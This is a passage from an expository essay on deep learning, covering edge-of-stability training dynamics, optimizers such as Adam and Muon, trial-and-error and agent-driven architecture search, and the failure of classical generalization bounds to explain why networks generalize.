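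The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but it did not diverge and soon began to fall again. For the rest of training the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

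To check that the learning rate was what held the sharpness down, they trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately rose again until it reached the new limit of 300. They found the same pattern in many other networks, including a small transformer trained on text. With momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running combination of past gradients, the limit changes as the formula for quadratics predicts.

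Avoiding the edge of stability would require many more training steps. In a VGG image network with batch normalization, the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to about 2,228 if the steps were small enough, so staying below the limit would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues also tried the textbook rule of measuring the sharpness at every step and setting the learning rate to 1 divided by it. The loss fell steadily, but training was much slower than with a fixed learning rate based on the initial sharpness.

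So a standard assumption of convergence proofs fails at any learning rate an engineer would want to use, at least for networks like these. Engineers who chose the rate by trial and error lost nothing by not knowing the assumption, and one who insisted on satisfying it would have trained this network 50 times more slowly.

### Why the swings stop growing

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, offered a mechanism. A simple loss with two parameters, x and s, shows how it works:

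L(x, s) = ½sx² − as

For a fixed s, this is a valley in x with curvature s. The second term, with a positive constant a, rewards a larger s, so training tends to make the valley sharper. Gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηs)x

s ← s + η(a − ½x²)

If η = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the limit 2/η is 20, and s rises by about 0.05 per step while x is near zero. Once s passes 20, x swings from one side of the valley to the other, farther each time (at s = 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1). But x² is positive on both sides, so every swing also pushes s down. When x is 3 or −3, s falls by 0.4 per step. Soon s drops below 20, the swings shrink, and the cycle starts again.

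The usual analysis misses this because it approximates the loss by a quadratic, whose curvature is constant. Damian and colleagues added the next, cubic term and showed that when the weights swing a distance x along the sharpest direction, it contributes ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss. Gradient descent therefore lowers the sharpness as a side effect of overshooting. Up to a change of variables, the resulting equations are those of the classic predator-prey model, in which each population limits the other.

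They also proved that the equations closely track real gradient descent under certain conditions. The proof covers one unstable direction at a time, whereas real networks often have several. It also assumes that training pushes the sharpness upwards, and nobody has fully explained why it does. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyzes a simple function built to behave in the same way.

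### Central flows

When several directions are unstable, the swings interact, and their exact path is often chaotic. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) predicts the path's average over time instead.

In the two-parameter example, s can stay at the limit only if the average of ½x² equals a. With a = 0.5, the average of x² must be 1, and one can work this out without following any individual swing. The same reasoning for a network with weights w, sharpness S and one unstable direction gives a smooth path:

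dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. At the limit, it takes the only value that stops the sharpness from rising further:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖²

The path is called a central flow. A more general version handles any number of unstable directions.

The central flow predicted quantities that earlier theory could not: the smoothed loss curve, the size of the oscillations and, approximately, the weights themselves over long stretches of training. The tests covered six architectures, including a transformer, on a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The standard alternative, which treats gradient descent as smooth, continuous movement down the loss surface, departed from the actual path once training reached the edge of stability.

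However, the result applies only to full-batch training without momentum, and it is practical to test only on small networks because the flow takes so much computation. Its predictions get worse at high learning rates and with the ReLU, and they are generally less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than for squared error. With random batches, which language models train on, the sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value in the 2021 experiments. The derivation is also informal. In the terms used earlier, a central flow is a predictive law and a partial explanation, but not a guarantee. It still reveals more about how networks train than Adam's 2014 theorem would have if the theorem had been true.

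The same method also explains part of how Adam works. RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, divides each gradient by √v. People often assumed that this adapts the steps to the curvature of the loss, but it was unclear how it could, since v is computed only from gradients. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the swings are larger where the curvature is too high for the current step, which raises v and shortens the step. RMSProp also steers towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from the equations, the simulated training moved into sharper regions and slowed down.

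Their analysis also shows that RMSProp in effect solves a small optimization problem to choose its step sizes, and that one term in the problem slows training. Step sizes calculated without that term reduced the loss faster at the points they tested. Calculating them directly takes too much computation for a large network, so this is a lead for designing new optimizers rather than a finished method.

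### Muon and fair comparisons

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced in 2024, uses the fact that the numbers form a matrix. It keeps a running average of the gradient, as Adam does, and then changes this matrix so that it stretches all directions equally, a step called orthogonalization. For example, suppose the average gradient is

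| | |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 |

This matrix multiplies one direction by 1.98 and the perpendicular direction by 0.02. Adam would give all four entries steps of nearly the same size, so the first direction would still dominate. Muon sets both factors to 1, which leaves ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It approximates this result with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Engineers use Muon for the weight matrices inside a network and usually keep Adam for the other parameters.

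The idea has a theoretical precedent in Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018 that also multiplies gradients by matrices. With its running averages switched off, Shampoo does the same thing as orthogonalization. But Muon became known through a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW, and then used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. The company had to modify Muon because some scores in the attention layers had grown too large in earlier runs.

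Muon has no better guarantee than Adam in the online setting. Heilman and Mohanty extended their counterexample to it. A matrix with a single entry has only one direction, so Muon moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the direction set by the sign of the average gradient. On the gradient sequence 2 + δ, −1, −1, it takes one step in the right direction and two in the wrong one.

Claims that a new optimizer is faster depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the old one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested published claims that various optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. It compared ten optimizers, each carefully tuned, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon, were all matrix-based, but they were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and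 only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Rankings could also reverse during training, so researchers who stopped a comparison early could pick the wrong winner.

The largest model in that study was hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2, so the shrinking advantage does not show whether Muon was worth using to train K2. The finding does support the alchemy speech's complaint about weak experiments. A company choosing an optimizer would have learned more from this comparison than from any of the convergence theorems above.

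### Why these optimizers beat gradient descent on language models

Well-tuned gradient descent with momentum is competitive with Adam on many image networks but does much worse on language models. Cohen, Damian and colleagues cite evidence that the advantage of adaptive methods like Adam grows as batches get larger. Researchers had first suspected random noise from sampling batches, since a few unusual batches can produce very large gradients, but if that noise were the main cause, larger batches should narrow the gap.

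In 2024, Frederik Kunstner and colleagues proposed another cause of Adam's advantage over gradient descent. A few words make up much of any text, while most words are rare. Kunstner and colleagues found that gradient descent reduces the loss on rare words very slowly, while Adam makes progress on common and rare words at more similar rates. They also produced a similar gap between the two methods on images by making some categories far more common than others. This is good evidence that word frequencies matter, though they may not explain the whole gap. Adam's progress on rare words is also surprising given the 2018 counterexample, in which Adam fails because it gives too little weight to a rare but important gradient.

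The Adam and Muon updates both have neat derivations if their running averages are left out. Among all updates that change no single parameter by more than η, the one that lowers the loss fastest, to a first approximation, moves every parameter by exactly η. This is Adam with β₁ and β₂ set to zero. Muon's derivation instead limits how much the update to a weight matrix can change the layer's output for an input of a given length. Nobody has derived why these kinds of limits suit language models so much better than a limit on the overall length of the step, which gives plain gradient descent.

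## Choosing an architecture by trial and error

Theory gives engineers little help in choosing a network's architecture. The universal approximation theorem applies to almost every candidate, so it gives no basis for ranking them. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) reported Rahimi's charge that researchers have no rigorous criteria for preferring one architecture to another. Without such criteria, they have to train the candidates and compare the scores.

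These comparisons can easily mislead, because the scores also depend on hyperparameters. Suppose two designs are equally good, and random hyperparameter settings give accuracies with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If a researcher compares the best of 50 settings for the new design with a single setting for the old one, the new design will score about 2.2 points higher on average. The whole gap comes from tuning, but it makes the new design look better. A theory that predicted which design would do better would let researchers avoid both the search and the mistake. Careful experiments can also prevent the mistake, but they make the search require more computation.

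### Standards for comparing designs

Hutson's article covered a short paper that D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek, Alex Wiltschko and Rahimi presented at ICLR in April 2018. They argued that results in machine learning had improved faster than experimental standards, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. In one example, according to Quartz's *Google's engineers say that "magic spells" are ruining AI research*, researchers removed the extras from a translation system and it worked better, so its designers had not known which parts were helping. In another, Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned several language models with equal care, and the LSTM, a design from the 1990s that reads text one word at a time and updates a memory, beat more recent rivals. Mario Lucic and colleagues similarly found that, with enough tuning and restarts, most variants of generative adversarial networks reached about the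 same scores.

Sculley and his colleagues blamed incentives. Researchers earn recognition more for beating a benchmark, which the paper called a "win", than for producing knowledge. They also have little reason to spend a month tuning a rival's method. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind complained to *Science* that a paper that beats a benchmark is easier to publish than one that explains how a method works. François Chollet of Google said engineers rely on folklore to tune their systems, and Rahimi compared the field's methods to alien technology.

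The paper's remedies were all experimental:

- Tune every method in a comparison, including the baselines, with the same care.
- Run ablations, removing one component at a time to see what each contributes.
- Report results for separate slices of the data as well as the overall average.
- Run sanity checks, for example on altered data where the right result is known.

The third remedy matters because average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on part of the test set. Suppose 90% of the photographs in a test set were taken by day and 10% by night. A new design raises accuracy on the day photographs from 90% to 92% but lowers it on the night photographs from 80% to 70%. Overall accuracy still rises from 89% to 89.8%, which would appear on a leaderboard as an improvement.

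### Automated search

A computer can choose architectures by trial and error faster than people can. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) began the modern work on this idea. Its system designed convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image to detect the same pattern wherever it occurs. For each layer, the system chose a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chose which earlier layers to connect to the new one.

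These options give each layer 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible forms, and 15 layers have 105 possible connections between them. The search space therefore contains 64¹⁵ × 2¹⁰⁵, or about 5 × 10⁵⁸, ways to specify a 15-layer network.

A second network, the controller, proposed architectures by making one choice after another, each with some probability. The system trained each proposed network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on 5,000 others. The score R was the best accuracy over the last five passes through the data, cubed. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks: accuracies of 90% and 92% become scores of 0.73 and 0.78. The controller's parameters then moved in the direction

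(R − b) ∇ log P(choices)

where P is the probability that the controller gave to the choices it made, and b is a running average of earlier scores. A network that scored above b made its choices more likely next time, and one that scored below b made them less likely.

The system trained 12,800 networks this way, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. The training took 28 days according to one survey, *AutoML* (2019), and two weeks according to another, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), so it used somewhere between 11,000 and 22,000 processor-days. A follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), trained 20,000 networks on 450 processors.

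The best network found by Zoph and Le had a test error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, against 3.74% for a comparable network designed by people. This is a difference of nine photographs out of the 10,000 in the test set. A more refined version of the human design reached 3.46%. Zoph and Le also tuned the learning rate and some other settings for their network before its final training, and compared it with published figures for other networks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the tuning. It was still remarkable that a program could roughly match the experts, though experts had supplied the ingredients, including the ReLU, batch normalization and connections that skip layers.

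### Random search as a baseline

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the search algorithm contributed to these systems' results. By then, newer methods such as ENAS and DARTS had reduced a search to a few processor-days. Their inventors had compared them with random search, but had tried only one random architecture for ENAS and 8 or 24 for DARTS.

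Li and Talwalkar set out to test random search fairly. One version drew architectures at random, trained each one briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. It could try more than 300 architectures for a language model in two processor-days. Another version trained one set of weights shared by all the candidates, so it could score thousands of architectures without training each from scratch.

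They tested language models on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | How its design was chosen | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | By people | 57.3 |
| The same LSTM, retuned | By people, with automatic tuning | 56.3 |
| ENAS | Controller network | 56.3 published, 58.6 when others retrained it |
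| DARTS | Gradient descent on the design | 55.7 published, 55.9 in a new run |
| Random search, brief training | At random | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | At random | 55.5, then 56.5 in a second run |
| LSTM with a different output layer | By people | 54.4 |

Retuning an old design improved results as much as the published ENAS search did, and the best result in the table came from an architecture designed by people. The two runs of random search with shared weights differed by a full point, more than the gap between most of the methods.

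On CIFAR-10, the more sophisticated search method, DARTS, did slightly better than random search with shared weights. DARTS averaged 2.78% error in Li and Talwalkar's own run, against 2.92% over six runs of random search. Random search probably does well because experts have already filled the search space with good parts, and most ways of combining them work. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers on architecture search from leading conferences and found that none provided both the code and the random seeds needed to reproduce its results exactly.

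### Re-testing changes to the transformer

A team at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. It relies on an operation called attention, which scores how relevant other tokens are to each token, turns the scores into proportions with softmax, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. Researchers soon published dozens of changes to this design, most of them with experiments showing an improvement. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt many of these changes in one code base, trained the resulting models on the same data and, with few exceptions, with the same hyperparameters, and found that most of the changes did not help.

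| Design | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| Gated unit (SwiGLU) | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| RMSNorm | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 | 3.20 | 1.785 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 |
| Dynamic convolution | 257 | 2.65 | 2.047 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 |

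A gated unit computes two results from the same input and multiplies them, so that one controls how much of the other passes through. A mixture of experts replaces one block of the network with many alternatives, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, which adds parameters without adding much computation. The Switch Transformer is a simplified version that picks one expert per token. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced, did slightly worse here than the design the search started from.

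Fixed hyperparameters may favour the standard design, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the best still trailed the standard transformer at the same stage of training, 2.265 to 2.182. They also wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who answered all confirmed that the new code was correct. But several of the successful changes, including mixtures of experts, had originated in the code base used for the test, so small details of implementation may decide whether a change works.

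Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. To measure the noise, they trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds. Its average accuracy on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that, but with 19 changes, some can look good by luck, as Huszár had warned. After they corrected for this, two remained: Softpick, which sets the smaller attention proportions to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization layers.

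Even two may be too many, because the test treats the noise as precisely known when it was estimated from three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two sets of runs directly, which gave a p-value of 0.0053. The correction multiplies this by 19, giving 0.10, which is not significant by the usual standard.

At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed in all three attempts. Seven other promising changes still beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but the baseline was run only once. The study also found that loss can be a poor guide to usefulness. Replacing softmax with a simpler function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy from 48% to 32%.

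### If many designs perform alike

Defenders of trial and error can point out that it produced the transformer, gated units and mixtures of experts, none of which came from a theorem. When Noam Shazeer proposed gated units for transformers in 2020, he offered no explanation for their success and jokingly credited divine benevolence. By 2026 they were so standard that Zhao and colleagues included one in their baseline. The re-tests can even support trial and error, since the changes that engineers had widely adopted were mostly the ones that held up.

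A theory of architecture would also matter less if many designs performed about equally well. In 2023 Samuel Smith, Andrew Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks without normalization on about four billion labelled images. With similar amounts of computation, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers, reaching 90.4% on ImageNet. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and apply attention to them, had seemed for a time to make convolutional networks obsolete. Smith and his colleagues concluded that computation and data matter most to the performance of a sensibly designed network.

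This is good evidence against needing an elaborate theory to rank the best designs by final accuracy. But it applies only to sensible designs, which took people decades to identify. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, good designs differed by about a point, while bad ones lost up to 16. A theory could therefore be more useful for ruling designs out. HybridNorm's failure at the larger size, for example, fits a 2020 analysis showing that normalizing after a block instead of before it can make deep transformers unstable. Someone who took that analysis seriously would have tested HybridNorm's stability at 3 billion parameters before recommending it.

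### What theory offers: depth and symmetry

Some theorems do compare architectures. Depth separation results describe functions that a deep network can represent with few units and a shallow one cannot. Consider the tent function on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two ReLU units compute it:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

Feeding the output back into the same function produces a graph with two tents, made of four straight pieces. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so 20 layers with two units each produce 2²⁰, or about a million. A network with a single hidden layer gains at most one piece per unit, so it needs about a million units to produce the same graph. Matus Telgarsky proved in 2015 that much smaller shallow networks cannot closely approximate it.

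Like universal approximation, this theorem only guarantees what a network can represent, and it doesn't show that photographs or sentences resemble a sawtooth with half a million teeth. In practice the benefit of depth can be modest. Narang and colleagues varied the depth of their transformer while keeping the number of parameters almost constant. The loss was 1.857 with 6 layers in each half of the network, 1.838 with 12, 1.831 with 18 and 1.843 with 24, and an engineer could not have worked out from the theorem that 18 would be best.

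Symmetry has given designers more practical help. A cat is still a cat if it moves ten pixels to the left, so a layer that detects patterns should respond to a shifted image with a shifted output. For a 32-by-32 image, an unrestricted linear layer from 1,024 pixels to 1,024 outputs has about a million weights. If the layer must meet this condition (with pixels that leave one edge returning at the other), it has to be a convolution, which has only 1,024 weights. Nine weights remain if each output also depends only on a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, but this is a separate assumption about images that doesn't follow from symmetry.

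The same reasoning has guided network designs for chemistry. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, and mathematicians know which operations preserve this relationship. NequIP, a 2022 network for predicting these forces, used such operations throughout and outperformed earlier models with as little as a thousandth of the training data. Its designers used theory to decide what to build, and this helped in a field where training data are hard to obtain.

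The advantage of built-in symmetry can shrink with more data. Vision transformers have much less built-in shift symmetry than convolutional networks but still match them after enough training. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, had rotational symmetry built into part of its architecture. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, dropped this and learned from randomly rotated examples instead.

### Architecture search by AI agents

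Since 2025, researchers have handed the search to AI agents: language models that propose a change, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. Much of this work concerns linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention summarizes the text so far in a table of fixed size, S, and the work only doubles. DeltaNet, a popular version, stores a value v under a key k with the update

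S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

This update is one step of gradient descent, with learning rate β, on the squared error in recalling v from k. If k has length 1 and β = 1, the table returns exactly v for k after the update. So the baseline that agents tried to beat was already based partly on theory.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that their agents ran 1,773 experiments and discovered 105 state-of-the-art architectures. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet was nearly three times that of Mamba2, a well-known human design. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same two totals but specifies that the 105 architectures beat DeltaNet, which is a lower bar than beating its later successors. The search also began with notes from about 100 papers by human researchers. Beating a baseline does not show whether an agent searches better than chance,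 or whether it is better at designing architectures than at tuning them.

*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) compared three ways of improving the same small transformer, which had about 8.6 million parameters. One agent could change anything, another could change only hyperparameters, and a third method drew architectures at random. Each experiment trained for five minutes. On English text, the first agent cut the loss from 1.153 to 1.123, while tuning hyperparameters alone reached only 1.147, so changes to the architecture accounted for 81% of the gain. On chemical formulas written as strings of characters, tuning alone did better, with a loss of 0.581 against 0.586 for the first agent.

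The agent's lead over random sampling on English text was not statistically significant, even though random sampling could not tune hyperparameters. With only five agent runs and three random ones, a real advantage could easily have gone undetected. The short training runs are a bigger problem. Scores after five minutes agreed only moderately with scores after two hours, and a time limit favors designs that run faster as well as those that learn better. The agent's most useful changes, including gated units, were already familiar.

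*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result so far. Sixteen agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 80 attempts to improve on Gated DeltaNet-2, a design published the same year. Every candidate received the same total computation, so a design that needed more computation per token trained on less text. The team rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per step. The best design adds a second memory, a single list of numbers, alongside the table. When Liu and colleagues retrained it at 1.3 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size used in the search, it beat the baseline on language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieving facts from a text.

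This gain held when the two designs were compared at equal computation and at a different scale, which is not true of many designs proposed by people. However, both designs used the same optimizer settings, so the gain has not been tested with each design tuned separately.

Liu and colleagues gave each agent a profile of a different discipline, with its equations, standard assumptions and typical mistakes. One profile covered Bayesian filtering, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements, and another covered algorithms that summarize a stream of data in limited memory. When they ran the search without these profiles, it stopped improving early. The profiles might have helped only by keeping the agents from thinking alike, but the result fits the history of DeltaNet and the shortcut connection, which also drew on existing mathematics.

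## Error bounds that could not explain why networks generalize

Engineers rank architectures by test score partly because the mathematics of generalization has been a poor guide. Statistical learning theory studies when a model fitted to a sample will also do well on new data. Its main results are generalization bounds, proven limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. For a modern network, the classical bounds often allow an error rate above 100%, even when the network misclassifies only a few percent of new examples.

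### The simplest bound

Suppose a model misclassifies 30% of all the photographs it could ever meet. On 50,000 photographs drawn independently from the same source, its measured error will almost certainly be close to 30%. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For a model fixed in advance, n examples and any t above zero,

P(true error − measured error ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

With n = 50,000 and t = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1 in 22,000.

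The inequality does not apply directly to a trained network and its training examples, because training selected the network for its low error on those examples. The same problem arises when researchers report only the best of many runs. A bound therefore has to cover every model that training might have selected. Let H be a finite set containing all of them, and |H| the number of models in it. The chance that at least one has a gap of t or more is no greater than the sum of the individual chances:

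P(some model in H has a gap ≥ t) ≤ |H| exp(−2nt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

true error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, choosing among a million models loosens it only slightly. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 1.3 percentage points.

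A network with one million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. The natural logarithm of this number is about 22 million, which makes the bound on the gap about 15, or 1,500 percentage points. The bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples. An engineer who followed the formula would have chosen a far smaller network.

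Suppose someone can compress the trained network into a 5,000-bit file, using a method fixed before seeing the data. There are only 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ such files, so the bound falls to about 0.19. If the compressed network makes no training errors, then with 95% confidence it will classify at least 81% of new photographs correctly, however many parameters the original had.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, proves a more flexible version. Each model h gets a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data, and the weights add up to 1. If each model is allotted a share P(h)δ of the allowed failure probability, the same argument gives a bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. Equal weights give back the first formula. Giving shorter files larger weights produces a bound that covers files of every length, with a penalty for each network that depends only on the length of its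 own file. The bound is valid for any choice of weights, but weak if they are chosen badly.

### Measuring flexibility

The counting argument fails for infinite sets of models, so the classical theory measures how flexible a set is instead. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of examples that the models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three points in a plane in all eight ways, provided the points aren't in a row. They can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights, but the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of flexibility. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.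 With the right α, which may have to be large, such a curve can give any number of suitably chosen points any pattern of signs.

To compute Rademacher complexity, researchers keep the actual training inputs but replace their labels with coin tosses. They find the model that best matches the tosses, repeat this for many sets of tosses, and average the agreement. A score of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance. A set of models that can match any tosses scores 1, and its error bound is vacuous.

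A low value of either measure guarantees uniform convergence, which means that, given enough data, the training error is close to the true error for every model in the set at once. The classical advice was therefore to use an inflexible set of models or to add regularization, which discourages complicated solutions even if they fit the training data better.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether successful networks were inflexible in this sense. They gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs a random label from the ten categories and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the correct labels. The random labels had nothing to do with the photographs, so a network could fit them only by memorizing them.

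| Network, without regularization | Parameters | True labels: training, test accuracy | Random labels: training, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100%, 85.8% | 100%, 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100%, 76.1% | 99.8%, 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100%, 52.4% | 100%, 10.5% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. On new photographs they did no better than guessing. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 labels when pure noise replaced the photographs.

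Regularization could not account for the difference between learning and memorizing. Turning it off reduced the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels from 89.1% to 85.8%. The ImageNet network's accuracy fell further, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but that was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With two kinds of regularization on, the ImageNet network still learned 91% of the random labels. The one exception on CIFAR-10 was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when training penalized large weights.

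A short construction shows why memorization is possible. Project the examples onto a line so that each lands at a different point, and place the bend of one ReLU unit just before each point. A unit affects only the points to the right of its bend, so one can set the output weights from left to right, correcting one example at a time. If the points are 1, 2 and 3 and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1, the result is

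f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2)

For n examples with d inputs each, this takes 2n + d weights, or about 103,000 for full-size CIFAR-10 photographs. All the networks in the table have more than ten times as many. Ordinary gradient descent also found such solutions without any retuning, which was more surprising.

The paper won a best paper award at ICLR in 2017. Its authors included Recht, who wrote the alchemy speech with Rahimi later that year, and Rahimi's colleague Moritz Hardt.

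### What the experiment ruled out

Any bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method, the photographs and the number of examples is the same for true labels as for random ones. The small Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points with random labels, so a valid bound of this kind must also be at least 90 points with true labels, where the measured gap was 14.

This means that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot give useful bounds for these networks, at least when measured over every function the networks can represent. Counting only the functions that training can reach does not help, because training reached functions that had memorized random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case, fails by the same argument. Hardt and Recht had themselves used uniform stability in an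 earlier proof about gradient descent.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produced, such as bounds based on how much that network can be compressed. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, and almost no such list can be shortened appreciably. Anyone with the photographs and a network that memorized the labels can recover the whole list, so the network's file must be about that long too. The simple bound then comes to about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that learned nothing general. A network trained on true labels might compress to a much shorter file and get a useful bound from the same formula.

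The size of the weights also seemed a promising measure. When a linear model has more coefficients than examples, many solutions fit perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. For example, if 2w₁ + w₂ must equal 5, it finds w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. Zhang and colleagues fitted a related model to the MNIST handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2% without regularization. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but raised the overall size of the weights from 220 to 390. Small weights may help, but their size did not predict which model would generalize better.

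### Bounds that grow with more data

Researchers nevertheless developed many bounds based on the size of the trained weights or their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how these bounds change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the training examples were classified correctly by a fixed margin. Ten times as much data cut the test error by about 63%, but the weights also grew, and two prominent bounds increased almost fivefold. The weights in these experiments were updated after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

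Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence itself, using a linear classifier as an example. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal and a great many that carry random noise. During training the classifier picks up the signal, but it also stores a copy of each training example's noise. Give every example a score that is positive when the classifier is right:

| Example | Signal | Noise | Score |
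|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about +32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | close to 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier is right about nearly all new examples, because their noise has almost nothing in common with the noise it stored from the training examples. Reversing the noise in every training example produces a dataset that looks like any other from the same source, since reversed noise is exactly as likely as the original. But the classifier gets every example in that dataset wrong.

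Uniform convergence requires every classifier that training might produce to have about the same error on any typical dataset as on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter described a classifier with an error near 0% on new data but 100% on a typical dataset, so any bound of this kind must be close to 100%. They proved that the bound stays this high even if it covers only classifiers that training produces and that have a tiny test error. They found the same behaviour in a ReLU network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart.

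The proof covers specially designed tasks and training without regularization, so it does not show that uniform convergence fails for every practical network. It also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, discussed below, on the same tasks. In the linear example, deleting the stored noise leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but the theorem shows that this bound cannot carry over to the original classifier.

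Without a usable bound, researchers can still look for a quantity that predicts which networks will generalize. A reliable quantity of this kind would be a predictive law, even if nobody could turn it into a guarantee. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 such complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. A good measure should be lower for networks with a smaller gap between training and test performance. Most earlier studies had tried a measure on only a few networks. Jiang and colleagues varied the hyperparameters systematically and found that some measures failed surprisingly while others looked promising. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still describes the success of such measures as varied.

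### Bounds that are not vacuous

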